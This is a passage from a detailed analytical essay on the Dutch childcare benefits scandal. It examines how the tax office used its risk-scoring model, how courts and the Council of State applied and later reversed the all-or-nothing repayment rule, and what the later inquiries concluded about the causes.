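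The *Opdrachtomschrijving PwC onderzoek risicoscores* explains that the state secretary ordered an outside study because officials were not certain they now had all the information. PwC interviewed 56 employees and studied some 2,300 documents. It also used earlier searches of 46 shared mailboxes, but nobody searched individual employees' mailboxes. PwC concluded that it could not fully establish how widely the office had shared the scores.

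The best evidence comes from the screening team's "quick scans", short summaries of what the office knew about a suspected provider and its clients. PwC received 79 quick scans from the years 2016 to 2019. In 41 of them, the team had checked the risk scores of the parents and other claimants involved, more than 9,000 people in all. In three of those 41, the scores of 139 people contributed to the decision to start a CAF investigation.

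PwC also found two cases without a surviving quick scan in which staff gave the scores as a reason for drawing up an investigation order. One of these orders led to an investigation of 41 people, 15 of whom lost at least one benefit. Investigators also used the scores to choose whom to examine. In two investigations involving 2,220 people, they picked 130 who met at least two of six criteria. The criteria included a high risk score and an entry in the FSV, so a high score and a suspicion recorded by staff could be enough for someone to be picked.

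The ministry's statement of December 2021 was therefore wrong, but the documents do not support the opposite claim that the model drove the CAF investigations. Staff consulted scores in about half of the surviving quick scans, and in most of those the scores did not change the decision. The number of people who lost benefits as a result is unknown, because the office's final reports and the government auditors' figures differ on how many were involved.

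The Benefits office also used the scores in projects where several public bodies inspected addresses together. It took part in 73 of these projects and used scores to help choose 107 addresses in ten of them. For 56 of those addresses, the score was its only reason for choosing them. The partners did not investigate an address unless a second organisation also nominated it. Benefits changed at only 11 of the 107 addresses.

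In 2015 the office began a pilot called the Green Lane. It wanted to approve low-scoring claims without review, and drew samples to test whether they were correct. This supports Koemans's testimony that the office checked more than the claims it distrusted. But staff did not ask claimants or anyone else for information, so they could not have found errors that showed up only in a bank statement or a nursery contract. The office gave up the pilot in 2016 because the samples required too much work.

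PwC's account of the model's ordinary use is less convincing. PwC counted 61,591 reviews that ended in a lower award and concluded that the office had been able to spare more than 60,000 citizens from having to repay money. This assumes that each review concerned a different person and that the caseworker was right every time, although many parents had lost their benefit after one unanswered letter. Several employees also told PwC that caseworkers who knew a claim had scored high might have searched the documents extra carefully to confirm the risk.

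According to the factsheets, the suspicion in CAF 11 came from the health service's tip, the other agencies and the visits to childminders. The factsheets mention no risk scores. The office set up the screening team only in 2016, two years after it stopped the parents' benefits. Before then, colleagues investigating organised fraud could ask the data analysts for scores directly. The analysts usually agreed and kept no record of what they shared, so no one can now rule out that someone looked up the scores of the 302 parents.

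## Objections, courts and internal warnings, 2009 to 2019

Every parent under suspicion eventually received a written decision and had a legal right to have other people reconsider it. Few used that right. *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* reports that nearly 93,000 reviews of claims selected by the risk model led to 3,700 objections and 334 appeals to a court. Caseworkers had cut or stopped about 61,600 of those awards, so there was roughly one objection for every 17 awards cut or stopped and one appeal for every 184. The figures cover rent benefit as well as childcare benefit.

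About two-thirds of the objections and requests for revision in the sampled childcare files succeeded. Some of the people who did nothing presumably accepted the decision, but others may well have given up a decent chance of success by letting the six-week deadline pass.

### The office reconsiders its own decision

An objection officer worked for the Benefits office, used its file and applied the same all-or-nothing rule. If Anna had lost her benefit over a missing bank statement and now sent it in, the officer could restore the award. But if it confirmed that she had paid the nursery €420 too little, the officer would reach the same result as the caseworker.

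The Council of State (Raad van State) reviewed its own part in the scandal in *Lessen uit de kinderopvangtoeslagzaken* (2021). It concluded that the benefits office had made too little use of objections to correct mistakes and consider individual circumstances, partly because the office rarely held hearings. The state also subsidised legal help for court cases but not for objections, so parents were on their own at the stage where a mistake was easiest to correct.

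Objections could take years to resolve. The National Ombudsman criticised the delays in 2017, and in 2019 the backlog was so large that the benefits office moved caseworkers from reviewing the risk model's selections to handling objections. Partly because of these delays, the Council of State was still ruling in 2016 on benefit years before 2010. By then a parent would have needed to find bank statements that were more than six years old.

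A parent might also have to object several times. The office took separate decisions for each year on the advance, the final award, the reclaim and any payment plan, and a parent who missed one deadline could lose her right to challenge that decision. A second study, the Raad van State's *Verslag van de werkgroep juridische reflectie* (2021), reviews the Council's case law and describes how this affected a mother in the CAF 11 investigation. In July 2014 the office told her that it intended to stop her benefit, but not what was wrong. Its decision in August confirmed her advance for the months up to then and mentioned only in passing that the benefit had ended. In November it set her benefit for the whole year to zero. When she objected, the office argued in court that she should already have objected to the August decision.

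The law had a procedure for suspending payments, with its own conditions and right to object. The office told the judges that, for technical reasons related to its computer system, it had not used this procedure. It had instead changed the award for the remaining months to zero, which in its view had the same effect. The judges disagreed because the mother had lost the protection that came with a suspension, but they ruled in March 2017, two and a half years after her money stopped.

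### What the district courts saw

A district court was the first body outside the tax authority that could annul a decision. Many appeals failed before a judge considered them because the parent had not paid the court fee or had not stated the grounds for appeal in time. Many parents went to court without a lawyer, and some told the Council of State that they had struggled to find one.

The district courts published their own review in October 2021, and the Raad van State quotes from it at length. Most of the judges remembered the cases from 2010 to 2014 as fairly easy. Often there was no proof of any payment and no valid contract with the childminder, and some courts saw strong signs that parents as well as agencies were abusing the scheme. The judges therefore saw little reason to doubt the tax authority's decisions. Their memory of those early files may be accurate, but it also suggests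 how judges could have come to think poorly of such parents before the cases with small shortfalls arrived.

Judges saw very little of what happened after they had ruled. Under Dutch law, administrative judges decide whether a parent has to repay, while civil judges handle disputes over how the tax authority collects the money. According to the district courts, most of their judges did not know what collection did to individual parents. They could not see, for example, that the tax authority often ignored the part of a person's income that the law protects from creditors.

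The courts also did not rule on how parents had been singled out. An administrative judge assesses a decision on the grounds that the citizen puts forward, and the Council of State notes that nobody complained to it on appeal about risk profiles, the use of nationality or a blacklist. Parents could not object to a score they had never heard of, and the office did not tell even its own caseworkers why the model had selected a claim.

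### How a small shortfall came to cost everything

The Council of State received 1,875 appeals about childcare benefit from 2008 to 2020 and ruled on 1,591 of them. About 1,000 concerned awards that the office had set to zero. Childcare benefit cases were a small part of the Council's caseload, which is about 10,000 appeals a year. The Council usually scheduled 30 minutes for a hearing before a single judge and 45 minutes for one before a panel.

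The Raad van State's strict case law began with parents who could prove almost nothing, and its judges then extended it to smaller and smaller shortfalls. The figures below come from the Raad van State, except the percentages, which are calculated from them.

| Ruling | Cost of the childcare | Not proved or not paid in time | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2011 | about €60,000 (two years) | about €58,400 | 97% |
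| December 2012 | €9,275 | €1,999 | 22% |
| November 2013 | €10,394 | €1,406 | 14% |
| June 2016 | €9,589 | €296 | 3% |

In all four cases the Council let the office take back the whole benefit. A ruling of January 2018 is often cited as even harsher, because the parent could not account for €190 out of €17,061. But the judges did not decide whether another €2,000 or so counted towards that year, so the shortfall may have been larger.

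In December 2012, judges for the first time explicitly applied the all-or-nothing rule to a parent who had paid part of the bill. The childminder had agreed to give the father his own contribution as a present. He argued that he was at least entitled to benefit on the €7,276 he had paid. The judges did not answer this argument, and the earlier rulings they cited concerned parents who had proved little or no payment.

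They supplied a fuller justification on 2 April 2014, in the case of a mother whose two children each spent 53 hours a month with a childminder at €6.10 an hour. That came to €7,759.20 for 2009, but she was short of money and paid part of it only in 2011. The reasoning went roughly as follows:

1. A parent must show that she had childcare costs and how high they were.
2. The amount of benefit depends on the hours and the price that she agreed with the provider.
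3. The Childcare Act requires a written contract for the care.
4. If she paid less than the contract stated, and did not report a change in time, the care did not take place on the basis of that contract.
5. Without care based on a contract, she has no right to benefit for that year.

The fourth step is the weak one. A parent who is behind on her nursery payments owes that money under a contract, so her debt is evidence that the contract exists.

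The judges also had a practical reason. The office had argued that if it merely recalculated the benefit, parents would have no incentive to report their costs honestly, because a parent who claimed too much would either get away with it or still receive the amount she was entitled to. During the internal discussions before the ruling, someone raised the counterexample of income tax, where people who deduct too much do not lose their entire refund. The reply was that authorities often withdraw a whole subsidy when the recipient breaks its conditions. The office's concern was legitimate, but it could have fined people who gave false information, which would at least have required it to distinguish them from people who had fallen behind with a bill.

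In June 2016 the Council rejected the remaining defence. The parent who was €296 short invoked Article 3:4 of the General Administrative Law Act, which forbids decisions whose harm is out of proportion to their purpose. But that article also lets other laws limit how far an authority may weigh the interests involved, and the judges held that the Childcare Act and Article 26 of the Awir left no room for weighing them. The judges accepted that the office should ignore rounding differences, but they compared the €296 with the parent's own contribution instead of the total bill. He had failed to pay 23% of that contribution, which was too much to count as rounding.

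The absence of a hardship clause also counted against parents, because the judges correctly took it as a deliberate choice by the legislature. But before the Awir became law, another division of the same Council of State, which advises the government on bills, had warned that a mass scheme like this needed such a clause. The government did not follow the advice, and the lower house rejected amendments that would have added one.

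### Rotterdam disagrees

Judges at the Rotterdam district court reached a different conclusion from the same law and the same kind of files, ruling for some time that a parent was entitled to benefit in proportion to what she had paid. They sent the Council of State a letter about the issue, and judges from both levels discussed it at an informal meeting in February 2014.

The Council never answered the letter and did not address Rotterdam's arguments in its rulings. Between July 2014 and March 2017 it upheld nineteen appeals by the Benefits office against judgments that followed Rotterdam's reasoning. The district court then gave in. In 2021 the Council called its failure to reply a missed opportunity.

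The Rotterdam cases are the best evidence that courts could have ruled for parents under the existing law. The parents won in the district court but lost when the office appealed, which also shows how little a lower court can do alone.

### Small corrections

The Council did rule against the office on several other points. In June 2016, a week before the ruling on the €296, it decided that the office could no longer reduce an award more than five years after the end of the benefit year. In November 2017 it accepted contracts that lacked some of the required details, if invoices and other papers showed what care the parent had bought and that she had paid for it.

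In February 2017 the judges rejected the office's reading of the payment deadline, under which a parent who paid one monthly invoice late lost her benefit for the whole year. They found that the consequences would be disproportionate. This ruling is hard to reconcile with the strict line. Eight months earlier, they had ruled that they could not consider proportionality when a parent was €296 short.

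In the CAF 11 ruling of 8 March 2017, the Council made an exception to the requirement that a parent must have paid the costs of the entire year. Because the office had unlawfully stopped the mother's payments, the judges assessed the months before and after the stop separately. She only had to prove payment for January to August, but she still had to show that she had paid the full costs for those months.

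From 2015 the judges also steered about 100 cases towards a settlement, in which the office might agree to take a new decision or offer a payment plan. This was probably the best outcome for the parent at the hearing, but a settlement produces no published ruling, and the Council did not register these agreements or tell the district courts about them. The district courts therefore kept following the strict rulings without knowing how often the judges who had written them were avoiding the outcome those rulings required. The Council later concluded that the settlements had kept it from a more fundamental solution.

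Parents who tried other legal arguments also had little success. In July 2018, the Council held that reclaiming benefit from a mother who had used after-school care for her two daughters did not interfere with her right to respect for private and family life under the European Convention on Human Rights (Barkhuysen and van Emmerik, 2019, *AB 2019/22*).

### The reversal of 23 October 2019

The Council abandoned the all-or-nothing rule in two rulings on the same day, without a new law or a more sympathetic case to prompt the change. The first ruling concerned a mother who had not proved that she had paid €2,174 of her €15,769 bill for 2014, and about half of her bill for 2015. Her shortfall for 2014 was 14%, more than four times the share over which another parent had lost the whole benefit in 2016.

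The judges now read the Childcare Act as allowing the office to award benefit for the part of the costs that a parent had paid. Because the office had this discretion, Article 3:4 required it to weigh the consequences for the parent against the purpose of the decision.

The second ruling dealt with Article 26 of the Awir. A mother of five had to repay €34,566 for 2010, although the money had gone straight to the childminding agency and hardly any care had taken place. A criminal court had convicted two people of offences connected with false benefit claims, including hers. The judges decided that Article 26 obliges a parent to pay what the office reclaims, but does not oblige the office to reclaim the full amount. In their commentary on the ruling (*AB 2020/86*), Drahmann and Jongkind (2020) summarise the new rule as a duty to weigh the interests involved.

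Two months later the finance ministry published a decree in the Staatscourant (2019), the official gazette, with an example of how this worked. A provider charges €10,000 and a parent receives 90% of that, €9,000, in benefit, but she pays only €9,500 of the bill. The office now calculates her benefit from the €9,500, so she is entitled to €8,550 and repays €450. Under the old rule she would have repaid the full €9,000.

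The new method did not help parents who could not prove any of their costs, and a mother who could account for only half of hers still had to repay about half of her benefit. The two women who won did not get an immediate answer, because the judges gave the office 26 weeks to make new decisions. The judges also let the office decide what to do about everyone who had already lost.

According to the Raad van State, most legal scholars who have since written about the old reading consider it wrong, though a minority defend it. The strict reading of Article 26 has more supporters than the strict reading of the Childcare Act, but the Childcare Act mattered more because the office used it to set the award to zero in the first place.

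### Why the judges waited so long

In November 2021 the Council of State apologised to the parents. It concluded that it could and should have changed course earlier, and that it had been caught in a legal trap of its own making. More than sixty of its judges had handled childcare benefit cases over the years, and they had discussed the strict line intensively in 2014 and 2016. Some judges and staff lawyers recalled that colleagues had strongly emphasised treating like cases alike, and that it had been hard to voice dissatisfaction with the outcome of a particular case. Having many judges therefore protected parents less than one might expect.

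The Benefits office had also given judges a misleading picture of what a reclaim would do to a family. When judges asked about this at hearings, its representatives always replied that parents could get a payment plan unless they had acted with intent or gross negligence. The monthly amount would depend on what the family could afford, and after 24 instalments the office would not collect the rest. This persuaded judges that the consequences were manageable. In fact, the calculation ignored certain debts, so the monthly amount could be more than a family could afford. The gross negligence label also excluded many parents from a payment plan altogether.

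The judges could have found out more, because the law allowed them to investigate the facts themselves. The Council now thinks they should do this more actively when a parent without a lawyer faces a government department. Some parents had told the judges that documents they had sent to the office were missing from the court file, and in some of those cases the judges let the parent add information. It later emerged that the tax authority had withheld documents, but the Council writes that this had not come to light in its own proceedings. A court that relies on the office for the file can easily miss such a gap if the parent doesn't point it out.

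### Warnings from the ombudsman

In 2013, the risk model's first year, the deputy ombudsman questioned its indicator for whether a claimant had Dutch nationality. The benefits office explained how the indicator worked. According to the Ministerie van Financiën, the deputy concluded that the risk rules were not discriminatory in design but could be in practice.

That distinction was sensible, and it suggested the obvious test of comparing the people the model selected with everyone who received the benefit. The ministry published such a comparison in April 2022, almost nine years later. The deputy had no power to stop the model, and explaining how the rules worked could not show what results they produced.

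The National Ombudsman also criticised the government's harsh debt collection in 2013 and the Benefits office's lack of attention to individual circumstances in 2015. His best-known report, published in August 2017, dealt with about 232 families in the CAF 11 case. He found that the damage to them was out of proportion to the aim of preventing wrongful payments, and that the office had underestimated the risk to honest parents and could have chosen less drastic methods.

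The report was about the sudden stops, not the all-or-nothing rule. The Council of State had ruled against those stops five months earlier, and it later suspected that this was why its judges did not at first feel that the criticism applied to them. They were partly right, but both the report and their own ruling contained evidence of what happened to families who lost a year's benefit, which was just as relevant to the cases where they still applied the all-or-nothing rule.

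### The Palmen memo

Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax authority, responded to the CAF 11 ruling of March 2017 with a memo advising the office to compensate the parents. Unlike the ombudsman and the judges, she worked inside the organisation. She could raise the problem without a parent bringing a case, but she could only advise. In September 2021, the consultancy PwC reconstructed what had happened to the memo. According to the Raad van State's summary of PwC's finding, the tax authority ultimately did nothing with it.

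In 2017 a deputy director of the office spoke twice with the parents' lawyer about a solution. The office proposed to grant the benefit for every month in which a parent could still prove entitlement. That would have applied the court's ruling to the rest of the group, but it left the burden of proof with the parents and included no compensation for how the office had treated them.

The government's advisory committee recommended compensation for the CAF 11 parents in November 2019, two years and eight months after Palmen's memo. If the office had followed her advice, it could have spared roughly 300 families much of that wait. Her advice would not necessarily have helped the far larger number of families whose benefits the office had taken away without an unlawful stop, because the memo grew out of a ruling that left the all-or-nothing rule in place for them.

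### What parliament knew

Parliament could have changed the law at any time, but for years most of its members wanted the office to be stricter. In 2014 Siderius, a member of the lower house, proposed investigating the harshness and scale of the reclaims and relaxing the approach somewhat. The house voted the motion down. The judges knew about the political mood, and the Council of State lists it among the things that influenced them.

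Members of the lower house who asked questions depended on ministers for answers. Ministers routinely refused to release internal documents, saying they contained officials' personal opinions on policy. For years, ministers also gave the house incomplete information about the use of second nationality in the search for fraud. This made it hard for members to tell whether a parent's complaint reflected an isolated mistake or a pattern.

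In another CAF 11 case, the tax authority helped write the answers to parliamentary questions about its own conduct. On 24 April 2019 the Council of State ruled for a parent who had lost in the district court, deciding that the difference between her costs and her payments was too small for her to lose the benefit. Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat member of parliament, asked why she had needed to fight the tax authority all the way to the highest court. On 3 May a director at the tax authority sent the state secretary a note about the ruling, the Ministerie van Financiën's *Notitie n.a.v. uitspraak Raad van State over kinderopvangtoeslag* (2019), with draft answers to Omtzigt's questions attached.

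Officials also advised against looking for a way to grant the rejected CAF 11 claims under existing law. They wrote that the law and the case law left very little room for this, and that such a step would affect the foundations of the childcare benefit system. Less than six months later, the Council of State found that the existing law did leave room.

By the summer of 2019, individual court cases had become political issues. On 23 August, the Ministerie van Financiën wrote to parliament about a new judgment from Rotterdam, because three members had already asked questions and the recess had delayed the answers. That day was also the office's deadline to appeal against the judgment.

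### Were the checks independent?

A series of checks protects well if each can catch what the others miss. Suppose that an objection officer, a district court and the Council of State each miss 40% of wrong decisions, independently of one another. Only 6.4% (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4) would then get past all three. But if a decision is wrong because all three misread the law in the same way, they will all miss it, and so will any fourth check that relies on the same reading.

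The second description is much closer to what happened with the all-or-nothing rule. The office chose the reading and the Council of State accepted it. The office could then cite the Council's rulings as a reason not to change, and the Council overturned the judgments of district courts that disagreed. Even the ombudsman seems to have accepted part of the office's reading. Elbert, a tax adviser who attacked the rule in a law journal in May 2018, complained that the ombudsman thought parents could have known better once the office's website clearly mentioned their own contribution.

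The checks also depended on the same office for information. Judges relied on it for the file and for an account of how it collected debts, the deputy ombudsman for an explanation of the model, and ministers for information when they answered parliament. If the office left something out, it could mislead all of them at once.

The checks were not completely dependent on one another. The CAF 11 ruling, the ombudsman's report and Palmen's memo all reached critical conclusions about the treatment of the same group of parents within six months. The Rotterdam court disagreed about the law itself. In these cases people noticed that something was wrong, but those who saw it most clearly could not change the rule, and the highest court, which could, kept it.

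The Council changed its mind partly because of information from outside its files. In its rulings of October 2019 it cited the ombudsman's report and two publications by the WRR, the government's scientific advisory council, on problem debts and on how much paperwork people can manage. It also credits a lecture by the law professor Michiel Scheltema on 5 April 2019, which several of its judges attended. His example was a slightly simplified version of the Council's own ruling on the €296. A parent had received €10,000 and could account for all of it, but she could prove only €1,000 of her own €1,300 contribution and had to repay the full €10,000. Scheltema asked what had become of the principle of proportionality.

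## The inquiries of 2017 to 2024 and their dispute over the model's role

By the time the Council of State changed course in October 2019, the affair was already a political crisis. The lawyer for the CAF 11 parents, Eva González Pérez, had kept pressing their case. After the ombudsman's report of August 2017, two members of the lower house, Pieter Omtzigt and the Socialist Renske Leijten, repeatedly questioned the finance ministry about the affair. Reporters at the newspaper Trouw and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws obtained internal documents and spoke to parents. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the affair came to public attention in 2018.

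These people depended on one another. A parent could show a reporter her own letters but couldn't know how many other parents had received the same ones. Members of parliament could demand answers from a minister, and leaked documents helped them see when the answers were incomplete. Menno Snel, the state secretary responsible for benefits, resigned in December 2019.

In July 2020 parliament appointed a committee to question ministers and officials in public. It reported in December, and Rutte's cabinet resigned on 15 January 2021. In its written response, the cabinet called the affair a "black page" in the history of Dutch government and wrote of a "deep feeling of shame". The ministers stayed on as caretakers, with an election already due in March.

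### The first two committees

The government's advisory committee, the Adviescommissie uitvoering toeslagen, started work in 2019 under Piet Hein Donner, a former minister and former head of the Council of State. It described the office's treatment of the CAF 11 parents as institutional bias, meaning that the presumption of guilt was built into its working methods and did not depend on any one caseworker's prejudice.

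The Donner committee's questions prompted the office to analyse the 1,000 highest childcare scores, although the committee was not set up to study the risk model. *Analyse risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* includes the resulting table. Of the claimants with the highest scores, 86.9% were single, compared with 14.0% of the others, and 34.7% claimed at least 200 hours of day care, compared with 1.2% of the others. The office therefore had a profile of the claimants its model rated as the highest risk in the same month that it stopped using the model to select claims. The ministry sent the table to parliament two years later.

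The parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), examined what ministers and officials had known and done about childcare benefit fraud, and blamed parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. It also found why so many parents were labelled as having acted with intent or gross negligence. According to Amnesty International's account, the tax authority applied the label by default to parents it regarded as fraudsters if they had received more than €10,000 in a year or had to repay more than €3,000. The only purpose of the €3,000 limit was to help staff process thousands of requests for payment plans faster.

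If the office had reduced Anna's benefit in proportion, her debt would have been €378, far below that limit. Under the all-or-nothing rule, it was five times the limit.

### The regulator's decisions on nationality

The data protection authority investigated the narrower question of whether the Benefits office had been allowed to use nationality as it did. In July 2020 it concluded that using nationality in the risk model was unlawful and discriminatory. It also objected to how staff had used nationality to look for organised fraud, and to the office keeping records of Dutch citizens' second nationality that it no longer needed.

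Amnesty International, citing the regulator's report, describes a search for organised fraud that began with an alert about 120 to 150 people with Ghanaian nationality. Officials used a database query to select all 6,047 applicants with that nationality, and investigated them. The alert concerned at most 2.5% of the group, and the rest were investigated because they shared a nationality with those people. The risk model could not have singled out Ghanaian applicants, because on nationality it recorded only whether a claimant was Dutch.

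In December 2021 the regulator fined the tax authority €2.75 million for these violations. In April 2022 it added a €3.7 million fine over the FSV fraud register. Both fines were largely symbolic, since the state was in effect paying itself. They also came too late to protect anyone from the model, which the office had stopped using to select claims eight months before the regulator's first decision.

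To find unlawful discrimination, the regulator had to decide whether the office had a good enough reason to treat people differently by nationality. It did not need to count how many people had lost money, because the answer would have been the same if every selected claimant had eventually received her full benefit. The fines are therefore not evidence of what share of the reclaims began with the model.

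### Amnesty's case against the algorithm

Amnesty International published its report in October 2021. Its researchers worked from the regulator's findings, parliamentary documents and debates, and they put their conclusions to the government, which replied three times. They had no figures on who was selected or what happened to those people, because the ministry had not yet published any. The report therefore assesses the model's design and use on human rights grounds but could not measure the model's effects.

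The government told Amnesty that checking whether someone was a Dutch citizen was not the same as using nationality as a risk factor. Amnesty rightly rejected this. The model gave claimants a higher score for not having Dutch nationality, so nationality was a risk factor even though the model treated all foreign nationalities alike.

Amnesty went further and called the practice racial profiling. It argued that European courts treat common nationality as one possible marker of an ethnic group. In its view, a state may consider nationality when deciding who qualifies for social security, because it can reserve support for people with close enough ties to the country. But it said nationality is no evidence of dishonesty, so using it to look for suspects treats a group as inclined to break the rules.

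The last step is persuasive, since the ministry itself cited the Bulgarian fraud as one reason for the indicator. The step from nationality to ethnicity is weaker for this model, which only separated Dutch citizens from everyone else. "Racial profiling" better describes the Ghanaian search. Amnesty also cites reporting in Trouw that officials called families with Caribbean roots an "Antillean nest". Those families, too, had come under suspicion through manual selection.

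Amnesty wrote that the use of nationality revealed what the people behind the model assumed about foreigners. That is hard to establish. In written answers that the Tweede Kamer published in April 2024, the parliamentary inquiry committee said it had not investigated the intentions of those involved.

Two of Amnesty's technical descriptions need qualifying:

- **"Black box".** Amnesty used the term for a system whose inputs and workings are hidden from its users and from outsiders. That was true for caseworkers, parents and, for years, parliament. But the model was a logistic regression, and the analysts who ran it could see the weight of every indicator. The office could have told a parent why it had selected her claim and chose not to.
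- **"Self-learning".** Amnesty wrote that the model learned "independently and autonomously". It is true that nobody set the weights by hand, but they changed only when analysts re-estimated the model.

These corrections make the Benefits office look worse, because it cannot claim even the partial excuse that its model was inscrutable. It had chosen a fairly transparent method partly so that it could explain scores afterwards, but then withheld the explanations from nearly everyone who needed them.

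Amnesty also wrote that selection immediately led to the suspension of payments, which was true only of new claims.

Amnesty's *Xenophobic Machines* called the model a "small but important and underreported aspect" of the affair, although people often cite the report for the view that an algorithm caused the scandal. Amnesty stated that it did not attribute all of the harm to the discriminatory practices it described. DutchNews.nl's *Tax office algorithm led to racial profiling* (2021) quoted Merel Koning of Amnesty, who spoke of "a disgraceful process which included a xenophobic algorithm" when the report came out.

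The report's summary is easier to misread. It introduces the model, describes how hard it was for parents to find out what they had done wrong, and then states that "as a result" a national scandal followed, in which the tax authority falsely accused tens of thousands of parents. The qualification comes a few pages later, in the chapter on methods, so anyone who read only the summary could reasonably conclude that most of those parents were victims of the model.

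### The parliamentary inquiry of 2024

*Ongekend onrecht* had established what happened to parents. To find out how it could have happened, the lower house set up a second committee in February 2022, this time with the full powers of a parliamentary inquiry. The committee held 40 public hearings in September and October 2023, including hearings of Blankestijn, Veringmeier and Koemans. An election that November reduced it from eight members to three, but all eight had agreed on the conclusions.

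The Dutch House of Representatives committee published its report, *Blind voor mens en recht* ("Blind to people and the law"), in February 2024. According to the official English summary, the report covers about thirty years of fraud policy across social security and benefits. Its main conclusion is that all three branches of government were blind to their unjust treatment of citizens, and that the patterns behind this treatment still existed.

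The summary groups the causes under six headings: badly made laws, the treatment of small mistakes as fraud, the failure of legal protection, the misuse of data, decisions driven by money, and the role of members of parliament. Risk-based selection comes under the misuse of data. The committee concluded that the sharing of unlawfully processed data and unsubstantiated risk scores had "exacerbated" the harm, which implies that much of the harm had another origin. It also concluded that journalists, as well as politicians, had pushed for tough fraud policy. The Dutch press helped expose the scandal, but the broadcast about the Bulgarian fraud had also helped to rush the model into use.

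When members of parliament asked which small mistakes had cost parents their whole benefit, the committee gave examples:

- a wrong date of birth;
- an error in the length of the contract, the hourly rate, the number of hours or the agency's fee;
- a missing name or address for the child;
- a missing signature from the parent;
- incomplete proof of payment.

A caseworker has to read a contract or a bank statement to find most of these. A model that ranked parents by income and family size could make a review more likely, but it could not detect a missing signature. The model also did not set the penalty for a missing signature, which was the loss of the year's benefit.

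The inquiry's breadth helps to identify the cause, because some of the same problems arose where nobody used this model. The UWV, the agency that pays unemployment and disability benefits, fined people for mistakes in the information they gave under the 2012 law, which had raised the standard fine to the full amount wrongly received. The grounds for reducing a fine were very narrow. In November 2014 the Central Appeals Tribunal, the highest court for social security, ruled that every fine had to reflect the seriousness of the breach, the person's culpability and their circumstances.

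That was almost five years before the Council of State required a similar weighing of interests in childcare cases. The comparison is imperfect because the two courts applied different laws and a fine, unlike a reclaim, is formally a punishment. Still, the earlier case shows that an agency could be ruinously strict without a risk model, and that a high court could intervene.

### The inquiry's technical criticisms

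*Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling*, the government's file study of December 2024, lists the inquiry's criticisms of the model itself: an inadequate technical set-up, a lack of statistically relevant risk indicators, no statistical correction for bias, violations of equal treatment and privacy, and the spread of unlawfully processed data and scores. According to the inquiry, using the model had led to unequal treatment and stigmatisation.

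The evidence for most of this is strong, from the hurried launch to the unanswered letters that could turn into examples of incorrect claims.

The criticism of the indicators is harder to assess. The indicators helped to separate claims marked correct from claims marked incorrect, but nobody established how well they predicted real mistakes.

The inquiry also found that the office had confused the risk of error with the risk of fraud. The model had been designed to find likely errors, but once ministers and staff spoke of fraud, they no longer saw a parent near the top of the list as someone who might need help with a form.

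### Competing explanations

The broadest claim about the model, common in international accounts of the scandal, is that a discriminatory and opaque algorithm drove the harm. Amnesty made most of the arguments for this claim but did not make the claim in that form. The government has emphasised that the model only selected benefit claims, that a caseworker always made the decision, and that the damage came from the strict application of the law. The ministry's directorate for benefits, DG Toeslagen (2021), answered criticism of the model mainly by pointing out that it had been out of use since 2020 and that a new method was meant to meet all justified objections.

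The government's position is that the model only selected people for scrutiny, but in its analysis of April 2022 the ministry accepted that those selected could have suffered disproportionately. More scrutiny made it more likely that a caseworker would find a small error, and under the rule a small error had large consequences.

Suppose that 10,000 mothers are each €420 short on their nursery bill, as Anna was, and that a caseworker who reviews a claim always notices the shortfall. Caseworkers would review 1% of these mothers' claims if the selection were even-handed and 6% if it were biased.

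| Total the mothers must repay | Repayment in proportion (€378 each) | All-or-nothing rule (€15,120 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 reviewed | €37,800 | €1,512,000 |
| 600 reviewed | €226,800 | €9,072,000 |

The biased selection multiplies the total by six and the rule multiplies it by forty, so together they multiply it by 240. A fairer model would have helped these mothers a great deal, though much less than a fairer rule.

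The table doesn't include the people who would have been reviewed in these mothers' place. The office filled its list each month with as many claims as its caseworkers could handle, so if it had reviewed 500 fewer of these mothers, it would have reviewed 500 other people. Some of them would also have had a gap in their payments and lost a year's benefit. The total damage would probably have fallen somewhat, because better-off families received less benefit and so had less to lose, but much of it would have moved to different families. The selection bias mainly affected which families were harmed, and the rule had far more influence on how badly they were harmed.

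### A safety engineer's view

*Unsafe Social Welfare Systems*, a 2025 paper by Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe of Delft University of Technology, offers a third explanation, which does not look for a main cause. It analyses the tax authority using systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method that engineers use for aircraft and chemical plants. An analyst maps who controls what in an organisation, what instructions they give and what feedback they receive, and then looks for ways in which this can end in harm even if every part works as its designers intended.

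In such an analysis, an instruction is typically unsafe if someone fails to give it when it is needed, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or keeps it in force too long. The Benefits office did all four. Caseworkers failed to send reminders, reclaimed a year's benefit over a few hundred euros, stopped payments before the deadline for a reply, and kept people on the supervision list after they had turned out to be entitled.

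The Delft researchers identified three mechanisms, one of which was a lack of coordination. Several divisions entered and changed signals in the central register of risk signals, each by its own standards, so a caseworker could not tell who had recorded a suspicion or what anyone had done about it. The data got worse as the divisions' procedures diverged.

The supervision list also created a runaway feedback loop. Caseworkers reviewed claims from people on the list, and more reviews meant more chances of an adverse finding. Until 2019, the office used data from the list to train and test its risk models. People stayed on the list for an average of 4.8 years.

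The remaining mechanism was a misunderstanding about a tick box. Caseworkers used a mark called "1x1" to show that a case needed further assessment. Staff at the national debt collection centre had been misinformed and took it to mean proven fraud, which ruled out a personal payment plan. Both groups could follow the procedure as they understood it and together deny a mother a plan she could afford, although nobody had decided that she had committed fraud.

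This explanation is useful because it doesn't blame a single culprit, and it fits the inquiry's conclusion that all branches of government had failed. It explains particularly well why the human checks gave so little protection, because people later in the process relied on marks whose meaning they did not know. Public administration researchers use the term "digital cage" for a similar problem, in which the design of government databases excludes people on a large scale.

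The study is short, however, and relies on a single report by PwC for the facts of the supervision list and the tick box. Enbergs and colleagues describe how the feedback loop could amplify itself but do not measure whether it did. They looked at processes inside the tax authority, and their mechanisms leave out the all-or-nothing rule and the courts that upheld it. Explaining the scandal as a joint failure can also make every cause seem equally important. The tick box and the rule both contributed, but correcting the tick box in 2013 would have left most of the reclaims in place.

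### How many victims the model had selected

*Data-analyse uitkomsten handmatige behandeling na selectie door het Risicoclassificatiemodel Toeslagen* (January 2024) can be used to test roughly how much harm came through the model. It counts the people the model selected between 2014 and 2019 whom the compensation operation had recognised as victims, in some cases only provisionally. The last column compares their number with the 43,753 victims recognised by the end of 2025.

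| Selected for review of | People selected | Recognised victims among them | Share of those selected | Share of all recognised victims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
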